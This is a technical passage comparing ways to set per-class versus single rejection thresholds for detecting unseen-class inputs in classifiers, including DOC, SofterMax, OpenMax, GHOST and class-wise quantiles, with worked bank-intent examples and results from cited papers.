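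The same replacement would work for DOC, although it changes the thresholds. The simplest beta distribution that peaks at 1 has the cumulative distribution function x^a, with one parameter a. Fitted by maximum likelihood to the five lost-card scores, it has a ≈ 23, and 0.27% of it lies below 0.77. The half-Gaussian has the same 0.27% below 0.84. A lost-card report scoring 0.8 would therefore pass the beta threshold but fail the half-Gaussian one, even though both thresholds come from the same five scores and the same intended rejection rate. Even 600 scores would give little information about the lowest quarter of a percent of a distribution, so the threshold depends largely on the assumed shape.

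Because σ is measured from 1, it also depends on both the spread of the scores and how far their average lies below 1. If every example of a class scored 0.80, the scores would have no spread, yet DOC would compute σ = 0.2 and set the threshold to its minimum of 0.5. It would then accept a new input scoring 0.55, even though that is well below the score of every example in the class.

### Training scores and fresh scores

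Shu and colleagues compute σ from the training examples. A network usually scores these higher than new examples of the same class, and the gap grows with overfitting. Suppose the lost-card class's training scores were 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.995 and 0.990, while new lost-card reports scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. The training scores give a σ of 0.0053 and a threshold of 0.984, so DOC would reject four of the five new reports, even though the network scores the correct class highest for all five. A flat 0.5 cutoff would accept them all.

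How much this matters in practice probably depends on the score. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, studied a milder version of the problem with single cutoffs on intent classifiers. They first chose the cutoff on the same validation data that they had used to tune the classifier. They then repeated the experiment with a third of the seen-class validation examples kept away from the tuning and used for the cutoff instead. In both cases the cutoff was the one that maximized the sum of seen-class accuracy and the share of unseen inputs rejected. They compared the MSP with, among others, two scores based on distances between internal feature vectors. These are the macro-F1 figures on test data, in percent, for two of their seven datasets:

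| Score | 150 intents, reused data | 150 intents, held-back data | Banking, reused data | Banking, held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0 | 93.6 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.9 | 94.2 | 57.8 | 80.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 53.8 | 94.1 | 7.3 | 80.0 |

When the cutoff comes from reused data, the distance scores perform much worse, while the MSP barely changes. Khosla and Gangadharaiah attribute this to slight overfitting on the validation examples. For cosine similarity, there may be a simpler reason. The score is an input's highest similarity to any example in the validation set, so each validation example is compared with itself and matches perfectly. That would explain why the score separated seen from unseen inputs perfectly on the validation data in all seven datasets.

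A sigmoid output is much more like an MSP than a distance, which is mildly reassuring for DOC. However, the reused data in that study was used only to choose among versions of the classifier. DOC takes its scores from the examples used to train the network's weights, so its bias should be larger, especially for a large network trained for a long time on a few examples per class.

The obvious remedy is to compute σ from held-out examples. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) estimates the spread of each class's scores from a labelled validation set that must include every class, then cautiously uses the largest estimate for all classes. It also corrects for small samples, but if there are too few examples for the desired false rejection rate, the correction can't be applied and only the trivial upper bound of 1 is left. According to the paper, even the corrected estimate may be smaller than the true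 spread.

Estimating σ from held-out examples also leaves fewer for training. Shu and colleagues had about 100 validation documents per newsgroup, which is enough for a rough σ, but they were already using them to avoid overfitting. A bank with 30 example requests per intent would have to hold several out of training, and a σ computed from six scores depends heavily on the lowest one. In the lost-card example, leaving out the single score of 0.90 moves the threshold from 0.84 to 0.91.

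### One multiplier for every class

DOC gives each class its own threshold but applies the same multiplier, 3, to all of them. Shu and colleagues chose 3 because it is the number people commonly use for outliers and because it worked well in their experiments, and they report results for no other value. Changing it moves every threshold that is above the floor, and it also changes which classes are at the floor. For the two bank classes:

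| Multiplier | Lost card (σ = 0.053) | Balance (σ = 0.270) | Floor applies once σ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

With a multiplier of 1, the balance class finally gets a threshold above 0.5, but that threshold rejects two of the class's five training examples. Which row is right for the bank depends on how it weighs a false rejection against a false acceptance. The method doesn't determine this, so the developer has to choose a multiplier that reflects the bank's preference, just as the developer of an MSP system does with θ.

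People have treated the value 3 as a fixed part of the method. Shu, Xu and Liu (2018), in *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-World Classification*, applied DOC to images of handwritten characters and kept the default, although they tuned the main parameter of OpenMax, a rival method, by trying values from 0 to 2,000 in steps of 20. They describe DOC's threshold there as "much bigger" than 0.5, which is true only for classes with σ well below 1/6.

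The group that developed DOC took a different approach to rejection in L2AC, the classifier in *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification*. L2AC compares an input with a few stored examples of a class and outputs the probability that the input belongs to that class. One network does this for all classes, and its developers trained it on product categories that never appear in the test. They used a fixed rejection threshold of 0.5 to avoid adding another parameter to tune. This also suits their aim of adding classes without retraining, since a new class needs only examples and no threshold of its own. Adding a class to DOC, by contrast, requires retraining the network and then estimating σ again for every class.

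### Accepted by one class, labelled as another

DOC rejects an input only if every class's sigmoid output is below that class's threshold. Otherwise, it assigns the class with the highest sigmoid output. When the thresholds differ, that output may be below its own class's threshold, which can't happen with a single cutoff.

Suppose a request scores 0.80 on the lost-card sigmoid, 0.60 on the balance sigmoid and 0.05 on transfers. The lost-card score is below its threshold of 0.84, but the balance score is above its threshold of 0.5, so the system accepts the request. It then picks the class with the highest score, which is lost-card, and the assistant starts to block the customer's card even though that score was too low for a lost-card report.

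Two other rules would avoid this. The system could test only the class with the highest sigmoid against that class's threshold, which would reject the request in the example. Or it could choose the highest sigmoid among the classes that pass, which would classify the request as a balance enquiry. Code that AdityaKane2001 (2022) posted on GitHub uses the first rule, with the same mirrored fit and formula, and leaves the multiplier as a setting. It is third-party code, so it doesn't show which version Shu and colleagues ran.

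Testing only the top class is slightly stricter than the published rule, because an input that fails every threshold also fails its top class's threshold. The two rules differ only when at least two sigmoids reach 0.5 on the same input and the highest one misses its threshold. The 1-vs-rest training discourages this, but it is more likely when the input comes from an unseen class that shares features with two seen classes, which is the kind of input the thresholds are meant to reject. Someone reimplementing DOC would do better to test only the top class, or at least to say which rule they used.

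### SofterMax

DOC needs a network with sigmoid outputs, but many existing classifiers end in softmax. SofterMax, a 2020 method for detecting unknown intents in dialogue systems, applies class-specific thresholds to already trained softmax classifiers without changing their architecture.

First it applies temperature scaling with a temperature T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_m / T))

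SofterMax fits the temperature T on data from the seen classes. Fitting a temperature usually means minimizing the log loss on held-out examples, which brings the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. If a network is right 80% of the time but has an average confidence of 95%, the fitted T will be above 1, which lowers the scores. SofterMax then sets each class's threshold from the mean and standard deviation of that class's calibrated scores.

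Softening spreads out scores that would otherwise cluster near 1. For example, suppose a genuine balance enquiry has logits 5, −1 and −2, and the overdraft request from earlier has logits −1, −3 and −4.

| | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance enquiry | 0.997 | 0.93 |
| Overdraft request | 0.84 | 0.63 |

The order is the same in both columns, so a good cutoff exists at either temperature. But at T = 1 the cutoff has to fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale, where many of an overconfident network's mistakes also fall. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts the overdraft request at both temperatures.

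A threshold of the form mean − 3 × standard deviation, with both taken from the scores themselves and no mirror points, behaves differently from DOC's. If s is the ordinary standard deviation of a class's scores, DOC's σ satisfies

σ² = s² + (1 − mean)²

For the five lost-card scores, the mean is 0.958 and s is 0.032, so a threshold that starts from the mean would be 0.86 instead of DOC's 0.84. For a class whose scores are all 0.80, it would be 0.80 instead of 0.5. The difference matters more after softening, because a high temperature lowers the scores of every class. A threshold that starts from the mean falls with them, but one that starts from 1 soon reaches the 0.5 floor, and then the fitting has no effect.

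Softmax also removes the quirk in DOC's decision rule if every threshold is at least 0.5. Two softmax outputs can't both be above 0.5, so a class that passes its threshold is always the top class.

No temperature can restore the overall level of evidence that softmax discards. Fitting T on seen classes gives confidence values that are about right for inputs from those classes, but it provides no information about inputs from unseen classes. The full SofterMax system also passes the network's internal features to a separate novelty detector and combines its result with the output layer's, probably because the output layer alone was not enough.

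## Fitting each class's activations and then using one cutoff

A system with a single cutoff can still treat classes differently if its score depends on the predicted class. Let s be any score that rises with confidence, such as the top logit, and let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of that score over class k's training examples. Suppose the system standardizes the score and accepts an input predicted as class k when

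(s − μ_k) / σ_k ≥ c

Multiplying by σ_k and adding μ_k gives

s ≥ μ_k + c × σ_k

This is a per-class threshold on the original score, and the two rules accept the same inputs. DOC's threshold of 1 − 3σ has this form, with the mean fixed at 1 and c at −3, except where the floor of 0.5 applies.

Suppose the top logits average 6 with a standard deviation of 2 for the bank's balance enquiries, and 9 with a standard deviation of 1 for its lost-card reports.

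| | Check balance | Report lost card |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the logit, c = −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Threshold on the logit, c = −2 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold on the logit, c = −1 | 4 | 8 |

With c = −2, the system accepts a request with a top logit of 5 if the predicted class is balance and rejects it if the predicted class is lost card. Changing c moves every threshold in proportion to its class's spread. The developer therefore chooses one number, whereas Fumera and colleagues search for one threshold per class. But the developer can't raise the threshold for just one class that attracts many unseen inputs.

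The same argument works for any increasing function of the score, even if each class has a different one. It also means that the AUROC can measure the effect of per-class thresholds. The AUROC depends on how inputs are ranked, and standardizing changes their ranking across predicted classes but not within each class.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, tested this on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, to flag pixels of objects the network never trained on, such as a dog on the road. The top logit has a different range for each predicted class, so an unexpected object labelled as road can score higher than a real train. On 100 images containing real obstacles, standardizing the top logit within each predicted class raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 96.5%. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged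 fell from 38.1% to 15.5%. Both methods used the same network and logits, so the gain comes entirely from the class statistics.

Jung and colleagues then smoothed the scores across neighbouring pixels. This improved obstacle detection with standardized logits but slightly worsened it with raw ones, probably because averaging raw logits mixes values on different scales.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's replacement for the softmax layer, fits a model to each class's full set of logits instead of only the highest logit. An image of a hammerhead shark usually produces high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for dogs and baseballs. An unrelated image might get a high hammerhead logit without the other logits matching this pattern.

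Bendale and Boult call the list of logits for an input its *activation vector*. Many later implementations use the network's internal features, one layer earlier, in its place. The fitting has three steps for each class k:

1. Run the class's training examples through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Average their activation vectors to get the class mean.
3. Measure each example's distance from the mean and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The number of distances used is the *tail size*.

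The Weibull is a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its cumulative distribution function turns a distance d into a probability that the input is an outlier for class k:

W_k(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_k) / λ_k)^κ_k)

The fit supplies the shift τ_k, the scale λ_k and the shape κ_k. Since W_k rises with distance, rejecting every input whose outlier probability exceeds one fixed number would amount to setting a separate maximum distance for each class. Bendale and Boult considered this rule but thought the number would be hard to choose, because the right value depends on the unseen inputs. OpenMax uses the probabilities to adjust the logits instead:

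1. Rank the classes by logit and take the top α of them.
2. Give the class at rank r the weight w = 1 − ((α − r) / α) × W(d), where d is the input's distance from that class's mean.
3. Multiply each of these logits by its weight, and add up the amounts removed, z × (1 − w), to form the logit of an extra "unknown" class.
4. Apply softmax to all m + 1 logits.
5. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a global cutoff.

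The paper's printed formula has only the exponential where W(d) should be, so it would penalize inputs close to the class mean. The surrounding text describes the version above.

Suppose a request to the bank has logits of 5 for balance, 2 for transfer and 1 for lost card, with α = 3 and an outlier probability of 0.6 for the transfer class. Lost card, the lowest-ranked class, keeps its full logit however far the request is from that class.

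| | Check balance | Transfer money | Report lost card | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | |
| OpenMax, balance outlier probability 0.05 | 0.930 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| OpenMax, balance outlier probability 0.9 | 0.164 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.666 |

If balance enquiries in the training set usually had logits like these, OpenMax barely changes the result. If their logits usually had a very different pattern, OpenMax rejects the request.

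The adjustment works as intended only when the top logits are positive, because multiplying a negative logit by a weight below 1 raises it. The overdraft request had logits of −1, −3 and −4. Even if every class has an outlier probability of 1, OpenMax gives the balance class a probability of 0.68 and "unknown" only 0.18, so a cutoff of 0.5 accepts the request.

OpenMax can also change the predicted class, since it lowers some logits more than others. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, softmax correctly labels a police van, but OpenMax labels it an ambulance. Thresholding the MSP or a standardized top logit does not change the predicted class.

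#### The test on ImageNet and the choice of tail size

Bendale and Boult applied OpenMax to AlexNet, an early image classifier, and treated the 1,000 ImageNet classes as seen. They tested it on 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular to people but get high confidence from a network. With each method at its best cutoff, OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the MSP, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Fooling images made up half of the inputs to be rejected, and Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax rejects these much better than real images of unseen classes, so the gain on ordinary photographs alone may have been smaller.

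They used a tail size of 20, about 2% of a class's 1,000 or so training images, which gave the best balance between rejecting unseen classes and accepting seen ones. Larger tails made OpenMax reject more fooling images and more images from unseen classes, but also more images from seen classes, and the overall F-measure fell. Adjusting the top 10 logits worked best, and adjusting more made almost no difference.

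Other datasets needed very different tail sizes. On handwritten characters, Shu and colleagues got the best results with a tail size of 1,000. With 33 seen and 10 unseen classes, recall on the rejection class was 0.07 with a tail size of 20 and 0.239 with 1,000, so even the better setting missed about three quarters of the unseen characters. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), accuracy on unseen classes kept improving up to a tail size of 60 on handwritten digits, while large tails worked badly on HASYv2, a dataset of handwritten symbols.

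### GHOST

GHOST fits Gaussians instead of Weibull distributions, and it fits them to the network's internal features, the values from which the last layer computes the logits. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, take the training examples that the network classifies correctly and compute a mean and a standard deviation for every class and every feature. For a new input, the network picks the class k with the highest logit as usual, and GHOST adds up how far the input's features lie from that class's means, measured in standard deviations:

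deviation = sum over features d of |feature_d − μ_k,d| / σ_k,d

score = top logit / deviation

The system rejects the input if the score is below a global cutoff θ. This is the same as requiring

top logit ≥ θ × deviation

so each input gets its own threshold on the logit, depending on how unusual its features are for the predicted class. A value from a Gaussian lies 0.8 standard deviations from the mean on average. A network with 1,280 features would therefore give a typical seen input a deviation of about 1,020. With θ = 0.005, that input needs a logit of at least 5.1. An input whose features lie twice as far out needs 10.2.

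GHOST divides deviations by each class's own standard deviations, so the typical deviation is about the same for every class, however widely its features vary. But it doesn't standardize the logit in the numerator. If lost-card reports normally get higher logits than balance enquiries, they also get higher GHOST scores and pass the global cutoff more easily. Jung and colleagues' method corrects for this difference in logits but doesn't use the features.

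GHOST also keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The overdraft request has a top logit of −1, so its score is negative and any positive cutoff rejects it.

#### Results on ImageNet

Rabinowitz and colleagues used networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they changed only the score. They took the seen-class test images from ImageNet's validation set and the unseen images from four collections, including NINCO, whose makers checked that its pictures contain no ImageNet objects. The table shows results for MAE-H, a large vision transformer. MaxLogit uses the top logit as the score.

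| Unseen images | AUROC, GHOST | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | Class variation, GHOST | Class variation, MSP | Class variation, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, distant | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Other ImageNet classes, similar | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| NINCO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

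GHOST had the highest AUROC on all four. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of images from seen classes, it still falsely accepted 47% of the NINCO images, compared with 65% for the MSP.

The last three columns show how unevenly a single cutoff treats the seen classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues set each method's cutoff so that it accepted 10% of the unseen images. For each seen class, they computed the share of images that were accepted and labeled correctly, then divided the standard deviation of these shares by their mean. GHOST's ratio was about half the MSP's or less in most rows. Part of the difference may come from GHOST accepting more seen images at the same false acceptance rate, which raises the mean. But the MSP's losses were largest in the classes that the network already classified poorly, while GHOST's were spread much more evenly.

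These comparisons don't separate the effect of the class statistics from that of the features, because neither the MSP nor MaxLogit uses the features directly. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour score that does. On MAE-H, it scored close to GHOST on OpenImage-O (0.94 against 0.95), higher on the distant ImageNet classes (0.86 against 0.84), and lower on NINCO (0.84 against 0.91).

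The advantage was smaller on older or smaller networks. On DenseNet-121, the least accurate of the four networks tested, GHOST's AUROC on NINCO was 0.82, against 0.79 for both baselines. On the distant ImageNet classes, MaxLogit scored 0.79 and GHOST 0.77. GHOST also did worse than the MSP on both sets of other ImageNet classes under another measure, which also counts whether accepted images from seen classes get the right label. GHOST still had the lowest variation between classes.

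#### Are the features Gaussian?

Rabinowitz and colleagues checked their assumption with the Shapiro-Wilk test for departures from a normal distribution. They ran it on every feature of every class, which took 1,280,000 tests for MAE-H, and corrected for the number of tests.

| Network | Share of tests that rejected normality | GHOST's gain in AUROC over the MSP on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.56% | 0.03 |
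| MAE-H | 2.79% | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 3.13% | 0.06 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.27% | 0.03 |

They describe the rejection rates of about 3% as expected at 95% confidence. That seems too generous, because the correction they used is meant to keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%. If all the features were Gaussian, there should be almost no rejections, but there were about 36,000 (2.79% of 1,280,000).

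Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest running the test before using GHOST on a new network. DenseNet-121's poor results fit that advice, but Swin-T's results don't, because its features were the closest to Gaussian and its gain was no larger than DenseNet-121's. The score uses only means and standard deviations, so the exact shape of the distribution may not matter much.

### A few extreme points or all of them

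OpenMax's Weibull depends on the few training examples farthest from the class mean, and these are the most likely to be errors. Suppose 12 of a class's 1,200 training images have the wrong label, and the network has learned to predict that label. Both methods fit only correctly classified examples, which removes many labelling errors but not these. If the 12 images lie far from the others, they make up more than half of the data for a Weibull fitted to the 20 farthest examples, but only 1% of the data for a Gaussian.

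Rabinowitz and colleagues give this as a main reason for preferring Gaussians. Outliers still affect standard deviations, though. If 1% of a class's examples lie ten standard deviations from the mean on some feature, they raise that feature's standard deviation by about 40%, which makes GHOST more tolerant of unusual values on it.

The Weibull fit also requires the developer to choose the tail size, the distance measure and the number of logits to adjust, as well as the final cutoff. GHOST needs only the cutoff, although Rabinowitz and colleagues call the method "hyperparameter-free".

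Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tried 96 combinations of OpenMax settings on each of nine networks. The best tail size ranged from 250 to 1,000 with no clear pattern, and they concluded that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. They also had to multiply all the distances by a constant between 1.5 and 2.3. They suspect this was necessary because they fitted the Weibulls to the network's training images, whose distances may not match those of new images. DOC has the same problem with its training scores. The mismatch may affect GHOST less, because if new inputs deviate 20% more than training inputs in every class, all scores fall by the same factor, and a cutoff chosen on held-out data corrects for this.

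### Weibull methods in large-scale tests

Bisgin and colleagues compared OpenMax with the MSP, MaxLogit and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM), which fits Weibulls to the distances between a class's examples and those of other classes. They trained networks on three selections of ImageNet classes and tuned OpenMax and the EVM on images from extra classes that were not among the unseen classes in the test. The table gives the share of images from seen classes that each method accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted 10% of images from unseen classes. All four columns use the same ordinary softmax-trained networks.

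| Seen classes | Unseen classes | MSP | MaxLogit | OpenMax | EVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Devices, vehicles, food | 55.0% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 58.9% |
| Some breeds of dog | Other four-legged animals | 44.0% | 50.1% | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Mixed | Similar to the seen classes | 54.0% | 51.9% | 54.6% | 52.4% |

OpenMax clearly beat the MSP only when the unseen classes were very different from the seen ones. In that setting it was also the best method at a stricter cutoff that falsely accepted 1% of unseen images. It kept 55.4% of seen images, compared with 50.3% for MaxLogit and 31.9% for the MSP. When the unseen classes resembled the seen ones, all four methods were within three points of each other, and Bisgin and colleagues found no reasonable improvement over the MSP from any method they tried.

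In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz and colleagues say that neither OpenMax nor the EVM did much better than a good ordinary classifier. Their judgment carries some weight because Terrance Boult, who developed OpenMax with Bendale, co-wrote the paper. They still argue for class-specific models. PostMax divides by feature size regardless of the predicted class, but some classes normally have larger feature vectors than unseen inputs and others have smaller ones, so dividing by size would help with some classes and hurt with others.

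More recent results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the size of the feature vector. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compares MSP, MaxLogit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST on the same sets of networks. MaxLogit, PostMax and GHOST, whose scores are sensitive to feature size, generally did better than MSP and OpenMax. MaxLogit has no class-specific fit, so fitting can't be the whole explanation.

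The advantage depended on how the network was trained. Some training methods use example images from outside the seen classes and teach the network to give them small feature vectors. If those images resemble a seen class, that class's feature vectors shrink too, and scores like GHOST's then reject more of its genuine members. Van den Bergh and colleagues saw this on the large ImageNet tests but not on the small benchmarks, where the same training methods did very well.

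## Setting each class's threshold from a quantile of its scores

A developer can also set a threshold for each class without fitting a distribution. The network labels validation inputs from seen classes, and the developer groups them by predicted label. The threshold for a class is the score that 95% of the inputs in its group meet or exceed. This applies the 95% rule for a single cutoff to each class separately. It works with any score and, unlike DOC's half-Gaussian, assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed.

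Suppose the bank's network labels 100 validation requests as balance enquiries and 100 as lost-card reports, and the score is the top logit. These are the lowest scores under each label:

| Label | Eleven lowest scores |
|---|---|
| Check balance | 1.1, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 |
| Report lost card | 6.2, 6.7, 6.9, 7.1, 7.3, 7.4, 7.5, 7.6, 7.7, 7.8, 7.8 |

Rejecting the five lowest-scoring requests in each class requires a threshold of 2.9 for balance and 7.4 for lost card. A single cutoff that rejects ten of the 200 requests rejects only balance enquiries, because they have the ten lowest scores.

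| | Balance threshold | Lost-card threshold | Balance rejected | Lost card rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Class-wise thresholds | 2.9 | 7.4 | 5% | 5% |

An unseen request with a top logit of 5 and the label "lost card" passes the single cutoff but fails the class-wise threshold. An unseen request with a logit of 3.2 and the label "balance" fails the single cutoff but passes the class-wise threshold. Which rule catches more unseen inputs therefore depends on the labels the network gives them.

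The groups are based on the predicted class because the true class of a new input is unknown. The 5% therefore applies to requests that the network labels as balance enquiries, including those it labels wrongly. If the network mistakes a balance enquiry for a transfer request, the system compares its score with the transfer threshold.

The percentage can also differ between classes. The bank might accept 99% of lost-card reports and 90% of balance enquiries. In *SCRIB*, Lin, Glass and colleagues argue for class-specific targets in medicine, where a single cutoff mostly rejects inputs from the difficult classes, which are often the important ones. Their example is N1, a sleep stage that is hard to recognise. Their method searches for per-class thresholds that keep each class's error rate near a target the user chooses, but it addresses confusion among seen classes, not inputs from unseen ones.

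### Seven image classifiers

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compares the two rules on seven trained image classifiers. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues changed only the thresholds, keeping each network and score fixed. The images from unseen classes came from up to 19 collections, including animals, faces, fruit and cartoons. The table gives the lowest and highest acceptance rates among the seen classes, with the top logit as the score.

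| Seen classes | Network | Acceptance by class, single cutoff | Acceptance by class, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | DenseNet | 88.9–98.3% | 94.9–95.0% |
| 10 digits in house numbers (SVHN) | WideResNet | 91.0–96.7% | 94.9–95.0% |
| 43 German traffic signs | AlexNet | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% |
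| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | WideResNet | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | DenseNet | 82.5–100% | 93.8–95.0% |
| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | DenseNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% |

With a single cutoff, the system rejected more than a quarter of the images in the worst ImageNet class and none in the best. Rejection rates could vary much more between classes with other scores. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the seen examples, accepted only 0.8% of the images under one traffic-sign label, also with a single cutoff.

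The class-wise ranges look too narrow for a test on fresh images. The ImageNet test set has 50 images per class. Even if every class had a true acceptance rate of exactly 95%, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, but Guarrera and colleagues report 0.63. They probably set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure acceptance, in which case the rates would vary more between classes on new images.

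The false acceptance rates, averaged over the collections of unseen images, were mixed:

| Seen classes and network | Top logit, single cutoff | Top logit, class-wise | MSP, single cutoff | MSP, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Traffic signs | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
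| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Class-wise thresholds helped slightly on CIFAR-100 and clearly hurt on ImageNet. They accepted at most 94.9% of the seen images in any ImageNet class, so they rejected slightly more seen images overall than the single cutoff did, but they also accepted more unseen ones. On traffic signs, they were a little worse than the single cutoff with the top logit and much better with the MSP.

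The effect of class-wise thresholds also varied between collections. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and the MSP, the average false acceptance rate was 0.57 under both rules, but class-wise thresholds raised the rate from 0.61 to 0.68 on drawings of anime faces and lowered it from 0.52 to 0.46 on shrunken scene photographs. Guarrera and colleagues consider the losses acceptable in exchange for treating the seen classes evenly. That is reasonable for six of the networks, but the rise from 0.57 to 0.65 on ImageNet is substantial.

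### Changing class proportions

The overall false rejection rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by how common each class is. The bank's single cutoff falsely rejects 10% of balance enquiries and no lost-card reports, so the overall rate is 5% when the two are equally common. It rises to 8% if balance enquiries make up 80% of these requests, and falls to 2% if they make up 20%. With class-wise thresholds, the overall rate stays at 5% in all three cases.

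Guarrera and colleagues simulated changes in class proportions on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 100,000 pairs of random proportions, one for choosing the cutoff and one for the test. The more the two sets of proportions differed, the further the false rejection rate tended to stray from 5%. They report a typical deviation of about one percentage point. Even that can add many false alarms, because most inputs usually come from seen classes.

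Class-wise thresholds keep the rejection rate roughly constant only if nothing changes except the class proportions. The rate can still drift a little, because the threshold depends on the predicted class. If genuine balance enquiries become rare, misclassified requests make up a larger share of those labelled "balance". These tend to score low, so the rejection rate under that label rises.

Guarrera and colleagues also warn that an attacker could exploit uneven rejection rates by flooding the system with false alarms for certain classes, making it less sensitive to inputs that are actually from unseen classes. If an attacker sent ordinary ImageNet images from the worst class, the single cutoff would reject 27% of them and class-wise thresholds would reject 10%. Class-wise thresholds protect less against an attacker who picks unusual images of a class, since these may score low enough to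 be rejected under either method.

### When a set of thresholds is the best one

The mixed results make sense once one works out which thresholds are best. Suppose the aim is to accept as many seen inputs with the right label as possible while allowing a fixed number of false acceptances. For each predicted class k, let

- a_k be the number of seen inputs that the network correctly labels k, and f_k the density of their scores
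- b_k be the number of unseen inputs that the network labels k, and g_k the density of their scores

Lowering the threshold t_k by a small amount ε adds about a_k × f_k(t_k) × ε correct acceptances and b_k × g_k(t_k) × ε false ones. The number of correct acceptances gained per false one is therefore

R_k = (a_k × f_k(t_k)) / (b_k × g_k(t_k))

If R_k is higher for one class than for another, the developer can lower the first class's threshold and raise the second's, and get more correct acceptances for the same number of false ones. At the best thresholds no such trade is left, so R_k has the same value for every class. (This assumes that R_k rises with the score. If it doesn't, equal values may not mark the best thresholds.)

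Suppose the bank has 1,000 seen requests under each label, and its class-wise 95% thresholds are again 2.9 and 7.4. The table shows the number of requests whose scores lie within 0.1 of each threshold on the relevant side.

| | Check balance | Report lost card |
|---|---|---|
| Seen requests | 5 | 10 |
| Unseen requests | 10 | 1 |
| R | 0.5 | 10 |

Raising the balance threshold by 0.1 loses 5 correct acceptances and prevents 10 false ones. Lowering the lost-card threshold by 0.1 gains 10 correct acceptances and adds 1 false one. Together, the two changes give the bank 5 more correct acceptances and 9 fewer false ones.

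The 95% rule sets each class's threshold so that 5% of its seen scores fall below it. The rule uses f_k but not b_k or g_k, so it covers only half of the ratio. It gives the best thresholds if unseen inputs divide among the labels in the same proportions as seen ones and the classes' scores differ only by a shift and a stretch that affect seen and unseen inputs alike. A single cutoff is best if R_k is the same function of the score for every class. Real classifiers probably fit neither case exactly, so either rule can perform better.

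Guarrera and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 network gave most house-number images the same label. This supports class-wise thresholds, as they argue, because b_k is very large for that class and its threshold should be stricter. But a 95% quantile of seen scores would be the same however many house numbers the network assigned to that class.

Cai and Sun, in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, proved a more general result about statistical tests that fall into groups, such as tests on small, medium and large schools. The aim is to pick out unusual cases while limiting the share of ordinary cases among those picked. Here, each predicted class is a group, inputs from seen classes are the ordinary cases, and inputs from unseen classes are the unusual ones. The best procedure calculates the frequency-weighted density ratio within each group, then applies one cutoff to that ratio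 across all groups.

In simulations, this procedure beat both a pooled analysis, which ignores the groups, and a separate analysis, which holds every group to the same error level. Which of these two did better depended on the setting. The separate analysis fixes the share of rejected inputs that are seen, whereas the 95% rule fixes the share of seen inputs that are rejected. Both rules set the same level for every group, but the best level generally differs between groups.

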